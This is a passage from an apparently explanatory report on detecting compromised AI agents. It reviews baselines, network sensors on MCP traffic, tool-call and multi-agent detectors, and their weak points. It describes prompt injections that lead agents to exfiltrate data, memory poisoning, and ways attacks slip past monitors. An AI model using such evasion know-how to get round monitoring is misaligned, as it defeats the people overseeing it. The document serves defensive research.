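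Request-rate limits designed for people also work poorly for agents. According to the TechRadar piece, an agent can contact dozens of services within seconds in a single workflow. A limit based on human speed would therefore constantly flag ordinary work. Raising the limit to suit the agent can let attacks go unnoticed, because the amount of work varies so much between tasks. Suppose a research agent reads 20 files for an easy question and 2,000 for a hard one. An attacker who makes it read 40 extra files on an easy question stays far below a limit that allows for hard ones. A person who normally opens 20 files a day would stand out after opening 60.

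Shared accounts make the profiles even less precise. If an agent works under its user's account and the logs don't distinguish the two, the user's baseline will include the agent's activity. An agent that runs at night would then make night-time activity look normal for that user, which could hide a thief who logs in at night with the user's password. Giving each agent its own account avoids this.

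Checking which systems are used carries over from human users to agents much better than checking the hour or speed of work. The Exabeam piece gives the example of a finance agent, for which accounting systems are normal and personnel or software development systems are not. It also suggests checking whether the sequence of an agent's actions fits its purpose, because individually legitimate actions can do harm in combination. The piece offers no measurements, and Exabeam has an interest in selling such monitoring. The finance example is still sound, because a human accountant and a finance agent both need a limited set of systems, regardless of when or how fast they work.

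The Amazon Web Services (AWS) guidance *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies* recommends two sets of baselines for groups of agents. The conventional part uses GuardDuty, a threat detection service that monitors each agent role's requests to the cloud and flags an agent that calls a service it has never used before, or makes calls at unusual times or from unexpected locations. The agent-level part measures how the agents work together: how many messages they exchange, how often each workflow runs, how long responses take, how often each pair of agents produces errors, and which agents communicate with which. AWS warns customers not to start anomaly detection before collecting these baselines.

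In Microsoft's example, neither set would necessarily change. The email agent often consults the research agent and often sends email, so the attack uses an existing path at a normal rate. The coordination baseline would be more useful if the research agent started writing to an agent it had never contacted. AWS doesn't report how many attacks either method catches.

### A test of two conventional tools on MCP traffic

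Sohail tested how standard network tools respond to agents' tool calls. Agents use MCP to call remote tools over ordinary web connections, often in rapid succession, and Sohail reasoned that a network sensor could mistake this traffic for malware contacting its operator. A sensor that ignored all agent traffic would also be a problem, because it would give no warning if an attacker took over an agent.

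A Python program, rather than real agents, generated requests with chosen timing and size, and a mock MCP server answered them, usually with 500 to 2,000 bytes of data. Sohail defined eleven traffic profiles.

| Traffic imitated | Spacing or other feature of the requests |
|---|---|
| Person browsing the web | Irregular |
| Ordinary automated program | Irregular, in the background |
| Malware with default settings | Almost perfectly regular |
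| Malware under live control | Regular, about ten requests a second |
| Single agent | Irregular, with pauses while the model "thinks" |
| Several agents in a pipeline | Regular, at machine speed |
| Agent starting up | A burst, then silence |
| Pipeline with disguised timing | As the pipeline, with 20% random variation |
| Agent using HTTP/2 | Several requests at once over one connection |
| Agent posing as a browser | False browser identification |
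| Agent with large results | Irregular, with responses like database dumps |

Sohail tested each profile with TLS encryption hiding the content, with a proxy decrypting the traffic for inspection (as some companies' gateways do), and with no encryption. Each combination ran five times for 60 seconds, for a total of 165 runs and under three hours of traffic. Suricata searched the traffic with 44,236 active rules from a free public collection. A third tool, Zeek, logged the connections, and RITA scored them.

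Suricata raised no actionable alert on any MCP profile. The only matches came from unencrypted traffic in the start-up profile and the pipeline with disguised timing, and Sohail traced them to a missing header in the traffic generator. The paper reports a mean of 0.25 alerts over five runs for each of these two profiles, which would total 1.25 alerts, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. RITA scored every profile 0.0 under every condition.

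When TLS encrypted the traffic, Zeek could still compute a fingerprint of the client software from the handshake. The fingerprint indicated that the client was not a browser, but it matched nothing in a database of known malicious fingerprints. After decryption, the sensors could read the names of the MCP methods and their parameters, including terminal commands, database queries and file paths. A custom rule could search that text, but Suricata's standard rules had no patterns for it.

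#### Why the zeros say little about detection

RITA also scored both malware profiles 0.0, although it is designed to detect this kind of regular traffic. Sohail explains that each of these runs produced fewer than 12 connection records, and that RITA reports 0.0 when it has too few connections to calculate a score.

Sohail nevertheless treats the zeros for the MCP profiles as a real gap in detection. The argument is that the pauses of a language model produce irregular, skewed gaps between requests, and that RITA gives such traffic a low score. This can't explain the pipeline profile, which was as regular as a machine could make it and also scored 0.0. It is doubtful even for the single agent. RITA measures skewness from the quartiles of the gaps, as

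(Q₁ + Q₃ − 2Q₂) ÷ (Q₃ − Q₁),

which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for a symmetrical distribution. Sohail drew the single agent's gaps from a lognormal distribution with parameters 1.5 and 0.5. Its skewness by this formula is only about 0.17.

Too few connections would also explain the MCP scores. The paper gives no connection counts for these profiles. If the parameters are in seconds, the single agent averaged about 5.1 seconds between requests, or about 12 requests in a 60-second run. There may have been even fewer connections, because one connection can carry many requests. The second malware profile, for example, sent about 600 requests in a run but produced fewer than 12 connection records. Sohail judged 60 seconds long enough based on the number of requests, but RITA counts connections.

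RITA does detect simulated malware when it has more data. *Malware of the Day*, published by Active Countermeasures, the company behind RITA, describes beacons from Cobalt Strike, an attack tool whose traffic Sohail's default malware profile imitates. One beacon contacted its server every 30 seconds for 24 hours, and 2,859 of the connections arrived at exactly that interval. RITA rated it "Critical", its highest category, and gave the same rating to a beacon whose timing varied by 25%. A 60-second recording of either beacon would contain two or three connections. Besides the timing, RITA also detected in these cases that no other connection used the same browser identification. According to RITA's code documentation on pkg.go.dev, only such additional findings can raise a rating to "Critical", and the settings for beacon scores include a minimum number of connections.

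A fair test would record each profile for hours and confirm that RITA detects the malware before interpreting its scores for the agents. Without such a test, Sohail's results don't show that agent traffic escapes beacon detection, or that it would set off false alarms.

The Suricata result is sounder but narrower than Sohail's conclusion. The paper describes no malicious payload. The malware profiles copied only the timing of malware, so Suricata had no known attack to match, and the MCP profiles represented legitimate use. The test therefore measured false alarms, and there were almost none in a small sample of artificial traffic. Sohail also writes that data theft over MCP will not trigger the current rules. This is plausible because no standard rule matched the structure of MCP messages, but the test didn't include a theft.

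Sohail proposes two remedies. The first is a label in the TLS handshake that identifies a connection as agent traffic, so that a gateway can apply special rules without decrypting it. Legitimate software would use the label, but malware could copy or omit it. The second is a set of rules that parse MCP messages and check tool arguments for suspicious commands or large transfers. These rules would need decrypted traffic, and they would work much like agent-level detection, but on the network.

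### Comparing conventional and agent-level detection

A hijacked agent that uses an approved tool over its usual connection leaves very little evidence for a network sensor to detect, regardless of how a better beacon test turns out. The table compares conventional tools with detectors that read the agents' own records.

| | Conventional detection | Agent-level detection |
|---|---|---|
| What it observes | Connections, logins, programs, files | Model calls, tool calls, messages between agents |
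| What an attack changes | Destination, account, location, running program or known byte pattern; possibly nothing if the agent misuses its own access | Order of tool calls, their arguments, or the text that an agent reads and writes |
| Stability of the baseline | High for programs with fixed code, lower for users and network traffic | Often low, because paths differ between runs and a new model or prompt can shift them |
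| Evidence left for the analyst | Addresses, times, amounts of data, files; content only after decryption | The injected text and the action that followed, if the company records content; otherwise mainly names, times and sequence |
| Delay | Almost none for signatures; often hours for beacon scores | From a single step to a whole run; longer for patterns across many runs |
| Cost | Low where the tools are already in place; decryption adds expense and legal questions | Instrumentation, storage of sensitive text, and in some designs a second model to read it |

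Conventional tools have a clear advantage when the attack doesn't pass through the agent. Suppose an attacker copies an agent's key for a cloud service and uses it from another computer. The agent's traces would not show this, because the agent wasn't involved. The cloud provider's log would show the agent's account in use from a new location, which is the kind of event GuardDuty looks for.

Conventional tools are also good at catching connections to unknown destinations. In one of Sohail's scenarios, an attacker publishes a malicious MCP server in a public registry, and an agent finds it there and sends it confidential data. To the agent, this may be an ordinary tool call. A firewall that allows the agent to contact only ten approved addresses would block the connection without any model of normal behavior, and a log of first-time destinations would at least record it. These checks work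 less well for a research agent, which visits new websites all day, and they fail if the attacker moves the data through an approved service such as the company's own email.

Signatures are also still the quickest way to catch known malware an agent has downloaded or a known exploit against the server it runs on.

AWS advises companies to join their security records with their ag records, and lists keeping the two separate as a common mistake. A GuardDuty alert that an agent's role has called an unfamiliar service doesn't include the reason for the call. The coordination log may show that another agent requested it a second earlier. If so, an analyst can check that agent's inputs for the source of the request.

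## Detecting a compromised agent from its tool calls

A hijacked agent needs a tool to send a file, make a payment or delete a record. Many agent-level detectors therefore compare a session's tool calls with those of earlier sessions and score the difference. Forrest and colleagues similarly compared sequences of system calls, but tool calls also have readable arguments and results. Several recent experiments measure how much this content improves detection over using only the names and order of the calls. A hijack that only changes what the agent tells its user, such as a false summary, may not produce an unusual call.

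### Turning a session into a graph

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) represents one agent's finished session as a graph that a detector can score. Each point in the graph is a tool call. A sequential link joins each call to the next, and a data-flow link joins two calls when the output of the earlier one seems to feed the later one. To find data-flow links, the software checks whether the first 50 characters of a response reappear in a later call's arguments, or whether any of the response's first five words does, counting only words of more than four characters.

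Each call is then represented as a list of numbers, and Zavrak tested two versions. The metadata version contains the tool's name, the length of the response, and a hash of the arguments. The content version contains two 384-number embeddings, one for the arguments and one for the response.

The invented sessions below both consist of read_file followed by send_email, the pair of calls that Zavrak uses to illustrate a theft.

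| | Session A | Session B |
|---|---|---|
| File read | agenda.txt | payroll.txt |
| Response | "Agenda for Monday: budget, hiring" | "Salaries for March: Adams, 4,100" |
| Email | Agenda, to the team's mailing list | Salaries, to an unknown outside address |
| Sequential link | Yes | Yes |
| Data-flow link | Yes, "Agenda" reappears | Yes, "Salaries" reappears |
| Metadata | Same two tools, short responses | Same two tools, short responses |
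| Content | A meeting and an internal address | Pay data and an outside address |

The two sessions have nearly identical metadata. Their hashes differ, but hashes don't reflect meaning, so the hashes of agenda.txt and agenda2.txt are as unrelated as those of agenda.txt and payroll.txt. The embeddings differ clearly because one session is about a meeting and the other is about salaries.

Session B could still be harmless, because the user may have asked the agent to send the payroll to the company's outside accountant. Zavrak's graph doesn't include the user's request, so the detector can learn only which kinds of content usually accompany attacks.

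The software also doesn't look for data-flow links from responses longer than 1,000 characters, and the embeddings cover only the first 512 characters of each text. If an attacker hides an instruction far down a long web page, the detector won't read it and would have to recognize the attack from the calls that follow.

### How much content adds to metadata

Zavrak's main dataset, RAS-Eval, has 80 tasks in areas such as calendars, files and web search. It contains 605 harmless sessions and about six times as many attacked ones (3,797). In 82% of the attacks, the attacker changed both the arguments and the responses of tools. In the rest, the attacker changed only one. Zavrak trained detectors on 70% of the tasks, used 10% to decide when to stop training, and tested on the remaining 20%.

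A graph attention network, which updates each call's numbers using those of the calls linked to it, reached an AUROC of 0.64 with metadata and 0.89 with content. Zavrak reports that another type of network, GraphSAGE, also reached 0.64 with metadata, but this is a rough estimate because the standard deviation over three runs was 0.106. With content, GraphSAGE reached 0.917.

The links between calls added little. A network that received the same content without the links scored 0.896, about the same as the graph networks. The best results came from tree ensembles, which combine many small decision trees. For these, Zavrak reduced each session to the average and maximum of each embedding number across its calls. The most accurate ensemble, XGBoost, reached an AUROC of 0.975, with a recall of 92.7% and a false positive rate of 7.1%. Averages and maximums don't depend on the order of the calls,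 so they don't show whether the agent read the file before or after sending the email.

These results partly reflect the kind of attack in RAS-Eval. Swapping an argument or falsifying a response often leaves the choice of tools unchanged, so a metadata detector has little to detect. It should do better against an injection that changes the list of tools, such as one that adds an email to a session that would normally have none.

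Content didn't reveal every attack either. In one test run, GraphSAGE caught 87% of attacks that changed both arguments and responses, and 82% of those that changed only responses, but just 37% of those that changed only arguments. Zavrak attributes this to the embedding, which barely changes when one file path or identifier replaces another. This is a serious weakness because a theft may differ from ordinary work by a single email address.

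The scores were also much lower on a second dataset, ATBench, which has 502 harmless and 497 attacked sessions with over 2,000 different tools. The best detector reached an AUROC of 0.784 and caught 61% of attacks with a false positive rate of 21%. Zavrak attributes the drop to shorter sessions, typically two or three calls, and subtler attacks. When Zavrak pooled the two datasets and added sessions from a third source, XGBoost reached an AUROC of 0.986. But the added sessions were all harmless, so a detector could do well partly by recognizing where a session came from.

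RAS-Eval has a similar problem. Its harmless sessions come from eight language models, while all the attacks targeted one, glm-4-flash. A detector could therefore score well by recognizing that model's writing style, without detecting any attack. Zavrak found that metadata did not identify the model among harmless sessions (AUROC 0.41), but could not rule out that the embeddings did, which leaves some doubt about the 0.975.

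Zavrak's detector also judges a session only after it has ended, when the email has already been sent. The detector suits audits and investigations, and Zavrak does not propose using it to block attacks as they happen.

### Tests that share tasks with training

Zavrak kept the test tasks out of the training data because the usual method, assigning sessions to training and testing at random, gave misleading scores. With 80 tasks and 4,402 sessions, a random split puts nearly every task in both sets. Different tasks use different tools, so a detector can learn to recognize the task instead of the attack. For example, if most training sessions for a calendar task were attacks, the detector could label every new session of that task an attack and usually be right.

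The table shows how much this raised the AUROC of the graph attention network.

| Features | Separate tasks | Random split | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.640 | 0.898 | 0.258 |
| Content | 0.891 | 0.992 | 0.101 |

The metadata detector seems good enough to use when tested on a random split, but it does little better than chance on new tasks. The random-split score has some value for a company whose agent repeats the same few tasks every day, because the detector would have been trained on those tasks. The score is a poor guide to how well the detector would work for an agent that receives new requests. It could mislead even a company with repetitive tasks if attacks in the training data were concentrated on certain tasks.

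### Templates of normal work

Zavrak's detectors needed examples of attacks. In Zavrak's tests, training a network on harmless sessions before adjusting it with labeled examples gave no reliable advantage over using the labeled examples alone. With only 10% of the labels, the network scored 0.800 on RAS-Eval without the harmless-session training and 0.686 with it. For agents with a fixed routine, however, a detector can use records of normal work directly by turning them into rules.

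*Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) converts verified harmless tool calls into a finite automaton, which is a set of states and the permitted moves between them. For example, an invoice agent might be allowed to look up a supplier after reading an invoice, and to make a payment only after the lookup. Each move also has limits on the call's arguments. A gateway checks every call before it runs, which takes about 2.2 milliseconds.

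With the gateway in place, attacks from a public set had an average success rate of 5.6% across five scenarios. In the three scenarios with structured workflows, the rate was 2.2%, compared with 12.8% for Aegis, a scanner that examines each call on its own. The gateway caused 2.0% of harmless tasks to fail.

Dang also tested the rules on call order separately from the limits on arguments. Of 1,000 generated attempts to steal data, only 14 followed a permitted sequence of calls, and the argument checks stopped all 14. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such attempts that would get past the argument checks is 0 to 23.2%. When nobody kept the limits up to date, 18% of attacks that substituted synonyms got through. Dang concludes that the last line of defense is an exact list of permitted values for sensitive arguments. Checking the order of calls stopped most attacks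 in this test, unlike in Zavrak's, but in both studies the remaining attacks could be recognized only by their content.

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) addresses jobs that can be done correctly in several orders, which are difficult to represent as a fixed sequence. Its main example is a clinic agent that reads a patient's symptoms and consults the right medical departments. For a patient with ankle pain and anxiety, the agent needs to consult orthopedics and psychiatry, in either order. TraceAegis arranges the tools in levels, based on the order in which harmless sessions used them, and allows tools on the same level to be used in any order. It then splits each session into short paths, such as "read symptoms, analyze them, consult orthopedics", and uses a language model to summarize the conditions under which each path occurs.

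A new session has to pass two checks. The structural check flags any path that has not occurred before. The semantic check flags a known path taken under the wrong conditions, such as when the agent sends a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat specialist.

Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on the clinic agent and on an agent that submits purchase requests for a car maker. For each agent, they generated 1,300 harmless sessions and 300 abnormal ones, half with unseen paths and half with familiar paths whose content did not fit. They ran TraceAegis with five language models and asked each model to judge the sessions without it. With TraceAegis, F1 ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 for the clinic and from 0.74 to 0.94 for purchasing. Without it, F1 ranged from 0.67 to 0.87 for the clinic and from 0.51 to 0.85 for purchasing.

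Splitting the sessions into short paths was essential. Without this step, the rules mixed up visits to different departments and left out some of the conditions. F1 on the clinic agent fell from 0.95 to 0.50 with one model and from 0.97 to 0.76 with another, which is worse than the models did with no rules.

Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis at a technology company, on an agent that searches software for vulnerabilities in five fixed stages. In one attack, a payload that testers had hidden in a configuration file made the agent write its report before the verification stage and run a script that opened an outside connection. TraceAegis detected 132 of the 140 sessions in which testers had disrupted the agent's execution path. This 94.3% is a recall, although the paper calls it an accuracy, and there is no false positive rate for the company's ordinary work. The fixed order of stages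 also made detection easier, because any change to it was suspicious.

### Tracing each argument to its source

Whether an email recipient is appropriate depends on the user's request. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a contact named Lily. In some tasks, the user asks the agent to email her. In another, the user asks it to delete a calendar event, and an injected instruction tells it to send Lily an email written by the attacker. A list of approved addresses must either include Lily and allow the attack, or exclude her and block the user's real requests.

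Agent-Sentry records where each argument came from: the user's request, a trusted source such as the address book, or an untrusted one such as an incoming email. It then checks each action that has an outside effect, before the action takes place, in up to three steps:

1. A classifier computes 17 features, including the preceding calls and the share of arguments from untrusted sources, and estimates the probability of an attack. Below 0.33, the action goes ahead. From 0.66 upward, Agent-Sentry blocks it.
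2. For unclear cases, the software checks sensitive arguments against values from earlier harmless sessions. Known values from trusted sources pass.
3. A language model compares any remaining action with the user's request and makes the final decision.

In the example, Lily's address is on the list but came from an untrusted source, so the case reaches the third step. The language model blocks the email because the user's request doesn't mention one.

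Sequeira and colleagues tested Agent-Sentry on recorded sessions from seven agents that did jobs such as banking, travel and shopping. Of these sessions, 3,299 were harmless and 2,081 contained a successful injection. Agent-Sentry blocked 96.8% of the attacks and let 96.4% of the harmless sessions finish. The classifier alone decided 96.1% of actions, and 3.1% went to the language model.

Zavrak found that links between calls add little, but Agent-Sentry's links carry more information because they connect each argument to a source with a known level of trust. Agent-Sentry's test also used different attacks, in which injections led the agent to take an additional or altered action. The classifier does not interpret the text, but it needs the arguments and responses to check where a value came from, so OpenTelemetry's default fields would not be enough.

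The paper's abstract also gives results on two existing benchmarks, where a version with hand-written pattern detectors instead of the trained classifier blocked 94.3% of attacks and allowed 95.1% of harmless sessions. Sequeira and colleagues fitted this version's rules and list of known values to the same sessions on which they tested it. On sessions held back from fitting, it blocked 93.2% of attacks and allowed 87.1% of harmless sessions.

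Agent-Sentry also depends on the agent to report the source of each argument, and a hijacked agent could report a false source. Agent-Sentry looks for each argument's value in the raw text of earlier results, which exposes some false reports, but Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that this does not remove the problem. Tracking sources with software outside the agent would be more reliable.

### Scoring a whole multi-agent run

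The detectors described so far follow one agent at a time. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026) scores a complete run of a multi-agent system. It uses the text that each agent's model writes and measurements of the agent's work, including running time and the number of tokens and tool calls.

LumiMAS learns from harmless runs with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. It learns to reconstruct normal runs well, so a large reconstruction error suggests an abnormal run. The anomaly score is the mean squared error. For example, if three agents have scaled running times of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, and the network reconstructs them as 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, the score is 0.1² ÷ 3, or about 0.003. If an attack raises the third time to 3.0 and the network reconstructs it as 0.8, the score rises to 2.2² ÷ 3, or about 1.6. One autoencoder handles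 the measurements, another handles embeddings of the text, and a third combines the two.

Solomon and colleagues collected over 2,000 harmless runs for each application and tested on 100 harmless and 100 abnormal ones. The table gives the results for attacks, leaving out the tests on hallucination and bias.

| Attack | Detector | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection through a web page | Combined | 94.2% | 6.0% |
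| Injection by the user, average of three kinds | Combined | 84.2% | 23.8% |
| Memory poisoning | Combined | 60.8% | 65.4% |
| Memory poisoning | Text only | 71.2% | 28.2% |

The web page attack was easy to notice because it wasted time and tokens by leading the agent through one deceptive link after another. An instruction to forward one document would not cause this waste. Memory poisoning put false information in a database the agents consulted, so they worked much as usual and only the text changed. Adding the measurements to the text made detection of memory poisoning worse, and the combined detector flagged more harmless runs than poisoned ones.

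LumiMAS takes about 0.06 seconds per decision on average, which is fast enough to monitor live systems. The autoencoders can be trained on harmless runs alone, but Solomon and colleagues chose the alert threshold using 200 runs, half of them abnormal. A company with no examples of attacks would have to set the threshold some other way and might get worse results.

### False alarms on harmless runs

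Training a detector mainly on attacks can make it flag harmless work. Del Rosario (2026), in *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, adapted a language model with 8 billion parameters to read OpenTelemetry traces. The training data consisted of 80,851 examples, including 35,026 synthetic traces, and Del Rosario estimates that about 90% of it concerned attacks. (Zavrak's overview of earlier work describes this detector as a set of decision trees, which is a mistake.)

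The model correctly answered 74% of a set of multiple-choice security questions, up from 43% before the extra training. Del Rosario then gave it 30 traces to classify.

| | Called malicious | Called suspicious | Called harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 attacks | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| 15 harmless traces | 10 | 5 | 0 |

The reported false positive rate of 66.7% counts only the ten of 15 harmless traces that the model labeled malicious. The model labeled no trace harmless, so the rate is 100% if "suspicious" also triggers an alert. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 66.7% rate is about 38% to 88%.

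In one false alarm, a workflow queried a database, made a PDF and emailed the report, and the model labeled this data exfiltration. Yet when an agent really did exfiltrate data, reading a file of user accounts and contacting the attacker's website, the model labeled it only suspicious. Del Rosario then told the model that most business workflows are harmless and gave it two examples, but the results did not change. The training data had included too few harmless workflows, and the model had apparently learned to treat any series of steps as a threat.

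The next table applies results from these studies to the earlier example of 1,000 runs with 20 attacks. The false positive rate for TraceAegis is calculated from its published precision and recall. The tests used different agents and attacks, so the table is not a ranking.

| Detector and test | Recall | False positive rate | Precision with 20 attacks in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zavrak, XGBoost on RAS-Eval | 92.7% | 7.1% | 21% |
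| Zavrak, random forest on ATBench | 61.3% | 21.1% | 6% |
| TraceAegis, best result for the clinic | 96.3% | 3.3% | 37% |
| Agent-Sentry, own collection | 96.8% | 3.6% | 35% |
| LumiMAS, web page injection | 94.2% | 6.0% | 24% |
| Del Rosario | 60.0% | 66.7% | 2% |

On RAS-Eval, where most sessions are attacks, about 99% of XGBoost's alerts would be real attacks. Del Rosario's model would do slightly worse than picking runs at random.

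### What a baseline learns and when it becomes outdated

A baseline built from one agent's past sessions can capture which tools the agent uses, which steps precede a risky action, where sensitive arguments usually come from, and which recipients or accounts are familiar. These patterns are fairly stable for an agent with a narrow job. The normal content of an agent's work is much harder to capture when every request is different. Past sessions alone can't show whether today's user wants the payroll sent to a new accountant, so the detector needs the request itself to check that.

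Legitimate changes can make even a good baseline wrong. Sequeira and colleagues fitted Agent-Sentry to their own collection, then tested it on the original tasks of the two existing benchmarks, which involved the same seven types of agent but new requests. Agent-Sentry allowed only 64.4% of harmless sessions, down from 96.4%, but still blocked 90.9% of attacks, down from 96.8%. Both collections drew their injections from the same benchmarks, so the test changed the users' requests more than the attacks.

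Some of the false alarms came from the way users phrased their requests. In Agent-Sentry's own collection, users typically named the account to pay. In the benchmarks, a user might only ask the agent to read a file and pay the bill in it, so the account number came from an untrusted source, as it would in an attack. A company could cause the same shift by telling employees that they no longer need to type account numbers. Other false alarms came from sequences of tools that Agent-Sentry had not seen before.

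Refitting the baseline helps only if there is enough new data. The benchmarks had 126 harmless sessions across all seven agents. When Sequeira and colleagues refitted Agent-Sentry mainly to benchmark sessions, the version with the trained classifier allowed 69.1% of harmless sessions, while the version with hand-written pattern detectors allowed 87.1%. A few simple rules may therefore work better than a trained model right after a change.

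Solomon and colleagues found that they had to retrain LumiMAS after replacing a tool, but usually not after rewording a task without much change in meaning. Training takes about five minutes on a graphics processor or a little over an hour on an ordinary processor. Collecting the data takes longer. At 100 runs a day, a company would need 20 days to gather 2,000 runs, and it would have to make sure none of them contained an attack.

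Replacing an agent's underlying model can change both which tools it chooses and how it writes. Zavrak's check on glm-4-flash suggests that metadata may change less than wording, since metadata did not identify the model. But the check covered only one model on one set of tasks, and the metadata detector was too weak to rely on.

A detector can at least use the agent version and model name in a trace to recognize that its baseline comes from an older setup. These fields don't reveal a change in what users ask for. Before a planned change, a company could run a set of known harmless tasks on the new version and use the results to start a new baseline.

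## Detecting a compromised agent from messages between agents

A baseline of past sessions becomes outdated when an agent's work changes. A detector can partly avoid this problem by comparing the agents in a system with each other during the same run. If eight agents discuss a question and one keeps arguing for an answer that the others reject, that agent is suspect whatever the question. Such a detector needs the text, sender, and recipient of each message.

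### How a graph neural network combines messages

The detectors in this section convert each agent's text into an embedding and attach it to the agent's node in the interaction graph. Researchers have mostly tested them on four graph shapes: a chain, a tree, a star (one central agent connected to all the others) and a random network.

A graph neural network then updates each agent's embedding in steps called layers. In each layer, it collects the embeddings of the agents that send messages to agent i, combines them into one, and merges the result with agent i's own embedding:

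hᵢ(l) = COMB(hᵢ(l−1), AGGR{hⱼ(l−1) : j sends messages to i})

Here h is an embedding and l is the number of the layer. AGGR can be as simple as an average.

In the invented example below, each embedding is a single number that measures how unusual the agent's text is. A research agent writes to a summary agent, which writes to an email agent. In each layer, an agent's new number is the average of its own old number and its sender's. The research agent has no sender, so it keeps its number.

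| | Research agent | Summary agent | Email agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| After layer 2 | 8 | 6 | 2 |

Each layer carries information one step further, so after two layers the email agent's number reflects the research agent's text, although the two never exchanged a message. A real network uses hundreds of numbers per agent and learns during training how to weigh them.

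Combining messages gives the detector context. It can learn little from "Use the second address" without the message that listed the addresses. But combining messages also makes neighboring agents look more alike. The gap between the research agent and the summary agent shrinks from 8 to 2 in the example, so too much combining can hide the compromised agent.

### Learning from labeled attacks

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, trained a graph neural network to recognize attackers, using examples in which each agent was labeled as an attacker or not. G-Safeguard embeds each agent's responses so far and the messages sent between connected agents. After every round of discussion, it calculates the probability that each agent is under attack.

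To create the examples, Wang and colleagues had groups of agents answer questions from existing tests of common sense, exam knowledge and mathematics. In some runs, they told certain agents to spread a wrong answer. In other runs, the attack came through a tool or false entries in an agent's memory. The attack success rate was the share of agents that behaved maliciously or answered incorrectly.

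In a chain of agents running GPT-4o-mini, 29.06% of answers to the common-sense questions counted as successful attacks before any discussion. After three rounds, the figure was 45.93% without a defense and 27.50% with G-Safeguard, which blocks messages from the agents it flags. The measure counts every wrong answer as a successful attack, so the high starting figure probably consists largely of ordinary mistakes. The defense therefore helped by keeping the discussion from making the answers worse.

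G-Safeguard also worked on larger groups of agents than it was trained on. Wang and colleagues trained it on groups of eight and applied it to groups of 20 to 80. With 65 agents, it reduced the attack success rate after three rounds from 50.77% to 11.54%. The results were less consistent across models. When agents running Claude 3.5 Haiku faced tool attacks, the attacks succeeded more often with G-Safeguard than without it in all four network shapes. In the star network, the success rate rose from 16.67% to 25.00%.

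### Learning from normal runs and artificial noise

A company may have no labeled attacks to train a detector on, or its labeled attacks may not resemble the next one. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that G-Safeguard reached an AUC of 94 to 100% on attacks like those in its training data. When it was trained on prompt injection and tested on memory attacks, its AUC was only 60 to 64%.

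BlindGuard, the alternative that Miao and colleagues propose, needs only recordings of normal runs. It creates its own abnormal examples by adding noise to the embeddings of some agents:

x̃ = x + α · ‖x‖ · ε/‖ε‖

Here x is the embedding of an agent's response, ‖x‖ is its length, and ε/‖ε‖ is a random direction. The factor α sets the strength of the noise. Miao and colleagues chose 0.8, so an embedding of length 1 moves by 0.8 in a random direction. With hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly at right angles to the original embedding. The cosine similarity between the original and noisy embeddings is therefore about 1 ÷ √(1 + 0.8²), or 0.78, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

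Detection performance depends on α, the strength of the noise used to create artificial attackers. On prompt injection in a random network, AUC was 75.1% with α = 0.8, 52.4% with α = 0.03 and 62.7% with α = 10. Very weak noise leaves the artificial attackers almost identical to normal agents, and very strong noise produces examples unlike any real attack.

BlindGuard describes each agent by three embeddings: its own, the average of its neighbors' and the average of the whole system's. A small neural network turns these into one representation, z. Training pulls the representations of normal agents together and pushes the noisy ones away from them. In use, an agent's anomaly score is its average similarity to all N agents, with the sign reversed:

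s(i) = −(1/N) · Σⱼ sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)

The sum includes the agent's similarity to itself, which is always 1. Suppose three of four agents have identical representations and the fourth is at right angles to them.

- Each of the three identical agents scores −(1 + 1 + 1 + 0) ÷ 4 = −0.75.
- The fourth agent scores −(0 + 0 + 0 + 1) ÷ 4 = −0.25.

A higher score means a more unusual agent, so BlindGuard flags the fourth.

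#### Results on an unseen attack

The table compares the two detectors on memory attacks. G-Safeguard had trained on prompt injections, and BlindGuard had trained on normal runs.

| Network | AUC, G-Safeguard | AUC, BlindGuard | Attackers found, G-Safeguard | Attackers found, BlindGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 59.6% | 73.3% | 49% | 67% |
| Tree | 60.4% | 78.7% | 51% | 73% |
| Star | 64.0% | 75.6% | 55% | 69% |
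| Random | 60.4% | 78.2% | 51% | 73% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published AUC. The standard test in this line of research has eight agents, three of them compromised, and the detector always flags three, so for every attacker it misses, it wrongly flags an honest agent. If the detector finds a share r of the attackers, its false positive rate is 3(1 − r) ÷ 5. The AUC of such a yes-or-no result is the average of r and one minus the false positive rate, which is 0.2 + 0.8r. All eight AUC values in the table fit this formula for 60 test runs. Flagging three agents at random would find 37.5% of the attackers. G-Safeguard did only a little better than that, and BlindGuard missed about three in ten attackers.

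BlindGuard performed clearly worse than G-Safeguard on the kinds of attack G-Safeguard had trained on. Only 11 of its 24 AUC results exceed 80%, although Miao and colleagues call it comparable "in most cases", with an AUC above 80%. The lowest AUC is 59.6%, for prompt injection on mathematics questions with the agents connected in a tree.

Much of BlindGuard's performance comes from identifying the agent whose text differs most from the others', which can be done without the trained network. When Miao and colleagues applied the scoring formula directly to the untrained embeddings, AUC on memory attacks was only 0.9 to 4.9 points lower. On prompt injection, training raised AUC by 7 to 20 points in three agent networks but lowered it from 77.8% to 75.1% in the random network.

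BlindGuard is cheap to run. It lengthened a three-round discussion from 0.53 to 0.56 minutes, or about two seconds.

However, attack success rates are a poor guide to how well BlindGuard detects attackers. On the unseen memory attack in the random network, the attack success rate was 13.33% with both detectors, although BlindGuard found far more attackers. In one run on a star network, BlindGuard wrongly flagged the honest agent in the center, but the attack still failed. The outer agents could reach each other only through the center, so cutting off that agent's messages stopped the wrong answer from spreading.

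### When the compromised agents agree

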